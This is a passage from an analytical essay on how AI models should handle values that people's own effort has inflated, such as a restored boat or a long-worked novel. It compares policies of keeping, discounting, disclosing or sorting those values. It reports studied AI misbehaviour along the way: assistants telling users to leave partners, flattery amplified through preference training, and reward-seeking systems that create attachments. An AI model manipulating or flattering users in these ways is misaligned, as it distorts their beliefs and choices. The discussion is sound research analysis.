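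Bernheim and Rangel see a difficulty with letting people judge which of their own choices should count, because that judgment is itself a choice, and we would need a reason to give it more authority than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Regret is useful because it comes after she has experienced the result. If she swapped, still missing the old boat two summers later would favor Model A, while wondering why she had waited so long would favor Model B. But choosing something tends to make people like it more, so her contentment with the new boat might come from a need to justify the swap. Relying on regret also assumes that her later self is the better judge, and it requires her to make the swap first, unless the assistant can learn from how she felt after selling something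 else she had worked on.

Suppose she repeats the survey accurately, bets against her own boat, knows about dissonance, and still wants to keep it because she restored it. Model B as first described would then be false, since she doesn't overestimate the boat's quality. Someone could revise it to say that she overestimates how much the nine years matter. But no surveyor or panel of sailors could check that claim, and anyone who makes it needs an argument about how much such a history ought to matter to her.

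## Whether to keep, correct or ask about these values

An assistant will usually have to act, even if only by ignoring a boat listing, before anyone can show whether the extra 30 points the restorer gives her boat are a value or a mistake. Developers therefore need a policy for values that effort may have inflated. They have four main options: keep the value, remove the part due to effort, tell the person and let them decide, or divide the value into parts and treat each differently.

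### Four policies

An assistant that keeps the value unchanged would treat the boat as worth 90 when making plans. One reason to do this is that the boat and the summers she will spend on it are hers. Developers' published principles also lean this way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells its models to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life. At worst, the assistant would act on a false belief and help her plan an ocean crossing in a hull she overrates. It could also keep planning around an attachment she has begun to lose. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems strongly aligned to people's past preferences will fit their changing circumstances less and less well.

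An assistant could instead remove the part due to effort and plan around a boat worth 60. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) makes the best general case for this kind of help, though he doesn't discuss effort. He proposes AI-powered "Choice Engines" that would help people overcome biases and poor information while leaving them free to choose. One aim is to reduce "internalities", the harms people do to their future selves, which could include twenty summers in a slow boat.

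But if the attachment was a value all along, the assistant would be talking her out of something she rightly cares about. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, objects that whoever decides what counts as a bias also sets the standard for judging her choices. She might not notice, because becoming more like the system's model of her would feel like becoming more rational. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Who's in Charge?* that an AI risks disempowering a user when it substitutes its own value judgments for hers, however good its intentions.

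Telling the restorer about the better boat, the survey and the research on effort would leave the decision with her, but she may not want to make it. Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, points out that people sometimes choose not to choose, because they are busy or find the subject painful. An assistant that reported every better boat would make her reconsider each week whether to sell hers. Its questions could also change her answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe asking people for their preferences as an intervention in how those preferences form.

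The sorting policy would correct merit beliefs and respect special attachments. This fits the debunking argument, which is strong against merit beliefs and weak against attachments. It also fits Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment, under which a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers or her actions don't match her values. Leaving the restorer's false belief about the hull alone would disempower her in the first way, and pressuring her out of loving the boat would disempower her in the second. But the policy depends on sorting correctly. If she restates a refuted merit belief as an attachment, the assistant will protect it. An overconfident assistant could also mistake a sincere attachment for a merit belief and try to correct it.

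### Five decisions

The policies give different answers to practical questions:

| Decision | Keep | Remove | Tell | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a user's novel ready for publishers? | Accept her high opinion of it | Judge it like a stranger's and give her hopes for it less weight | Assess it and mention that people overrate their own work | Judge it like a stranger's, then help with whatever she wants to do |
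| Should the restorer move inland without her boat? | Plan around a boat worth 90 | Plan around a boat worth 60 | Explain the trade-off and ask | Correct her facts, then count her attachment |
| Should a member stay in a group that hazed him? | Take his loyalty at face value | Discount his loyalty | Explain the research and let him decide | Check his beliefs about the group and respect his friendships |
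| Should a club pay for one member's project? | Count all his enthusiasm | Count only what he would feel without the work | Inform all the members and let them vote | Test his claims and count his attachment as one interest among many |
| Should a model for millions learn from such judgments? | Yes | Only after removing the effect of effort | Ask users about their own cases | Learn how people want their attachments treated |

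The novelist is asking whether her book is good, so keeping her own opinion of it serves her badly. Six years of work may have convinced her that the book is superb, but they won't influence publishers. A general warning about effort would help her little more, since it would apply equally to someone who had written a masterpiece. She needs to hear that the second chapter repeats the first. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly calls for models that give critical feedback when appropriate and don't steer users with an agenda. To guard against flattery, a developer could have the model read the manuscript in a new conversation that doesn't mention who wrote it or how long it took.

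Removing the effect of effort would produce the same honest assessment, but it could also lead the assistant to suggest that she drop the book and write a more saleable one. She wants people to read this novel, so an assistant that sorts would still help her print fifty copies for her friends if publishers are unlikely to take it.

Suppose someone offers the restorer a job far from the sea, and the job is worth 80 to her before she counts the loss of the boat. If the assistant keeps the value of 90 she places on the boat, moving leaves her 10 points worse off ($80-90=-10$). If it removes the effect of effort, the boat's value falls to 60 and she gains 20 points by moving ($80-60=20$). The two policies lead to different choices for any job worth between 60 and 90.

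Asking works well here, because she has already requested help with the move and will live with the result. The assistant should first correct any mistake that affects her plans, such as expecting $40,000 for a boat that will fetch $15,000. It could also suggest that she rent the boat out for a year while she tries the city, since she might never be able to buy it back if she sold it. But if her husband would have to turn down a job to stay near the water, the assistant should ask him too before planning around 90, because he would also be giving something up for her attachment to the boat.

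A student who was beaten during his fraternity induction asks whether to stay another year and help run the next one. If the assistant takes his loyalty at face value, it may be rewarding the members for beating him. But it can't simply discount his loyalty either. In the fraternity study, fun contributed far more than harshness to solidarity, so a large part of his loyalty may have nothing to do with the beatings.

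An assistant could also go wrong by telling the user what to conclude. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, and in some of them the AI called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, without helping them work out what they valued. If the student believes that nobody gets hurt in these inductions, an assistant could correct that. It could also ask what he would miss if he left. If he is in danger now, his safety comes first. Sharma and colleagues make the same exception for users in a crisis.

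Whether he should help run the induction is a separate question, because the next recruits would be the ones beaten. All four policies concern how much weight to give his own values, and none would entitle him to hurt other people because he has come to believe that being beaten did him good.

**The shared budget.** A sailing club can afford one project. Tom has spent four years restoring the club's old launch and wants money to finish it. The three other members want a ramp to the dock. Suppose an assistant adds up their ratings:

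| Project | Tom's rating | Each other member's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the launch | 90, including 30 from his work on it | 20 | 150 |
| Build the ramp | 20 | 40 | 140 |

The launch wins if Tom's attachment counts in full. Without the 30 points it adds, the ramp wins by 140 to 120. The restorer bears the burden of her own attachment, whereas the burden of Tom's would fall on the other members. Counting it in full would also favor members with the most free time and encourage people to start work on a project before the vote.

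*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cautions that individual preferences can be a poor guide for systems that serve groups, and recommends recording the reasons behind them. If one member can't get her wheelchair to the boats without the ramp, her 40 reflects a need that can't be seen from the number alone. Li also notes that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, so the member may have given the ramp only 40 because she has got used to staying ashore.

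Tom's attachment should still count. Scrapping the launch would hurt him, and the club could let him finish it with his own money. But it would make no sense to tell him about the research and leave the decision to him, because it isn't his alone.

Removing the effect of effort is most clearly right when training a model for millions of people, because a user's reasons for preferring her own draft don't apply to strangers. The developer can therefore keep the extra value she places on her draft out of general quality scores without settling whether it was a bias. The model could still learn how people want an assistant to treat the things they're attached to. For example, many novelists might want an honest assessment of their book but no lecture about keeping it.

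Ratings given at the time may be a poor way to learn this. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. But approval was well below average when there were signs that a user had already acted against her values on the AI's advice, often with regret. Because the comparison is observational and users rated whole conversations, it doesn't show that they liked the distorting parts. Still, the pattern suggests that developers should also ask for ratings later, once people have seen the results.

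The researchers also tested whether choosing answers with a standard reward model would make disempowering ones less common. They had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to elicit such answers. For each conversation, they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the answers in general.

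Scale can make a small bias grow. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a model that developers repeatedly retrain on the outputs users pick, while users' tastes drift toward what the model produces. Suppose that half of a model's answers flatter people's work, and users pick a flattering answer over a plain one 55% of the time. If developers show users random pairs and train only on the winners, a share $p$ of flattering answers becomes

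$$p^2+2p(1-p)\times0.55=p+0.1\,p(1-p)$$

The share rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round and to about 73% after ten. These figures assume that users' tastes stay the same. The share would rise faster if users came to like flattery more as they saw more of it. Wei and colleagues prove that such a system can settle permanently on whatever had a large enough early advantage.

They also prove that enough outside data prevents this. In the example, if half of each round's training data came from a fixed source with equal numbers of flattering and plain answers, the share would settle at about 52.5%. Wei and colleagues ran their experiments on small image generators and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so they demonstrated the mechanism but didn't measure its effect in current assistants. Where effort may have shaped people's preferences, the outside data should come from people who didn't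 work on the drafts they judge.

### Systems that create attachments

The restorer loved her boat before she had an assistant. But a system that earns reward when people are satisfied could also create attachments. Suppose someone asks an assistant to buy her a dinghy. A finished one would be worth 60 to her each season. A kit would give her a miserable first season, worth −20, but she would then value the dinghy she had built at 90 a season. Over $n$ seasons, the totals are

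$$\text{finished: } 60n \qquad\qquad \text{kit: } -20+90(n-1)=90n-110$$

The kit is the more satisfying choice from the fourth season on. An assistant that maximized her satisfaction over ten seasons would buy it even if she didn't want to build anything. One that looked only one season ahead would buy the finished dinghy and take over any other work she disliked at the time, so she might never grow attached to anything by making it.

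Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems whose actions can change what people want. They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences count when a person changes. Five of them give these results for the dinghy over ten seasons, if nothing but building the kit would change her preferences:

| How the assistant judges each option | Finished | Kit |
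|---|---|---|
| By what she wants in each season | 600 | 790 |
| By what she wants at the end | 600 | 790 |
| By what she wanted at the start | 600 | 520 |
| By what she would have wanted without the assistant | 600 | 520 |
| By the next season only | 60 | −20 |

Carroll and colleagues compare the first of these objectives to that of recommender systems that maximize clicks, and the second to standard RLHF, because annotators judge an answer after it may have influenced them. Judging by what people want at the end is especially dangerous, because a fraternity that beat its recruits would score perfectly if they all said afterwards that the beatings had been worth it.

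Judging by a person's original preferences can also go wrong. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. An AI that served his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write while he was miserable. This approach can also lock in the original preferences. The restorer's assistant met her in the ninth year, so the preferences it started with already include her attachment to the boat. If she began to tire of the boat, the assistant would have a reason to revive her affection for it.

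Carroll and colleagues also consider a much more cautious rule, under which the assistant could act only if every version of the person it might bring about would consider the action at least as good as doing nothing. Swapping the restorer's boat for the one worth 80 would fail this test, because she would lose 10 points by her present values, even though a version of her without the attachment would gain 20. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes, so the rule would probably recommend it in many real cases.

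Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how an AI may change people. A later version of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would cap how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, which in education might be a human tutor. For the dinghy, the baseline could be an honest boat dealer, who would mention that kits exist but wouldn't secretly order one. They also want people to endorse the changes, judged by the preferences they end up with. By itself, that test has the same weakness as judging by final preferences, since hazing could make a recruit loyal enough to pass it.

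Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable in one story and objectionable in another, so we can't separate good influence from bad by the numbers alone. The figures for the kit would fit both a woman who asked for one because she wanted the pride of building it and a recruit who suffers for ten weeks and is devoted for years. The woman knew what she was choosing and got a usable boat, but the recruit may have known little about the beatings, and the group may not be worth his devotion.

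Taking work away from people changes them too. Cosmos Institute cites a finding that high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments but 17% lower on exams they took without it. This is evidence about skill rather than attachment, but people can lose both by handing over the same work. Under Anthropic's constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants a piece of code without learning to write it. The restorer might be happy for her assistant to order varnish but not to book a yard to put on the last coat.

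### Paternalism

Sunstein's 2017 paper describes paternalism as influencing people's choices for their own good, in the belief that their own choices won't promote their welfare. Critics say that people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, and that they have a right to choose even when they would choose badly. Both objections apply to an assistant that lowers the restorer's valuation without telling her, but not to one that insists on a survey before she takes paying passengers, because the survey protects the passengers.

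Someone who favors correcting these values can reply that leaving them alone is also a choice. If the assistant hides the better boat from her, that may be why she keeps her own. Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems will affect people's preferences whether or not their designers intend it, and Kanwal and Tran say that systems that structure interaction are "never neutral".

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks keeping a value requires no justification, but it doesn't show that correcting the value is just as respectful. An assistant might hide the listing because the restorer asked it to, or because a developer decided that owners like her are too sentimental to see such things. She wouldn't learn about the boat either way, but the assistant would be carrying out her decision only in the first case. It also matters whether she can find out what the assistant is doing and change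 it.

Sunstein suggests a compromise he calls simplified active choosing, in which people can choose for themselves or accept a default. The assistant could ask the restorer once whether she wants to hear about better boats, and let her say yes, say no or leave it to the assistant.

Cosmos Institute doubts that a right to opt out is enough. Drawing on John Stuart Mill, it argues that people develop judgment by making choices, so someone who follows a system's advice for a decade may no longer be able to tell when to reject it. The exam result makes this plausible but is weak evidence about effects over a decade. The worry applies less to the restorer, who knows a lot about boats, than to someone who has let an assistant make every large purchase since she was eighteen.

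### What each policy would need

An assistant that keeps values as it finds them needs to know what they apply to. If it has recorded that the restorer worked on this particular boat, it is less likely to conclude that she likes all heavy boats. It should also check occasionally that she still feels the same way.

To remove the effect of effort, a developer has to estimate its size. That is feasible for training data, because the developer can compare how people who worked on a draft and people who didn't judge the same text. There is no comparable method for one woman's judgment of one boat, and the effect varies too much to use an average as an estimate of hers.

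An assistant that tells people about these values needs rules for when to interrupt them. It should ask before doing anything it can't undo, such as accepting an offer for the boat, and otherwise respect a request not to raise the subject. Asking neutrally is also hard, because "Would you like a better boat?" and "Would you give up the boat you restored?" could describe the same exchange.

To decide whether to keep, correct or ask about these values, the assistant needs to record how good the restorer thinks the boat is separately from how much she wants to keep it, along with her reasons. It can check her opinion of the boat's quality against surveys and sale prices, but it should change its record of how much she wants to keep the boat only when she changes her mind.

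These records would also be useful to other people. Sunstein warns that self-interested parties could use Choice Engines to exploit people's biases. A marina that knew how much the restorer loved her boat could raise her mooring fee with little risk that she would sell it.
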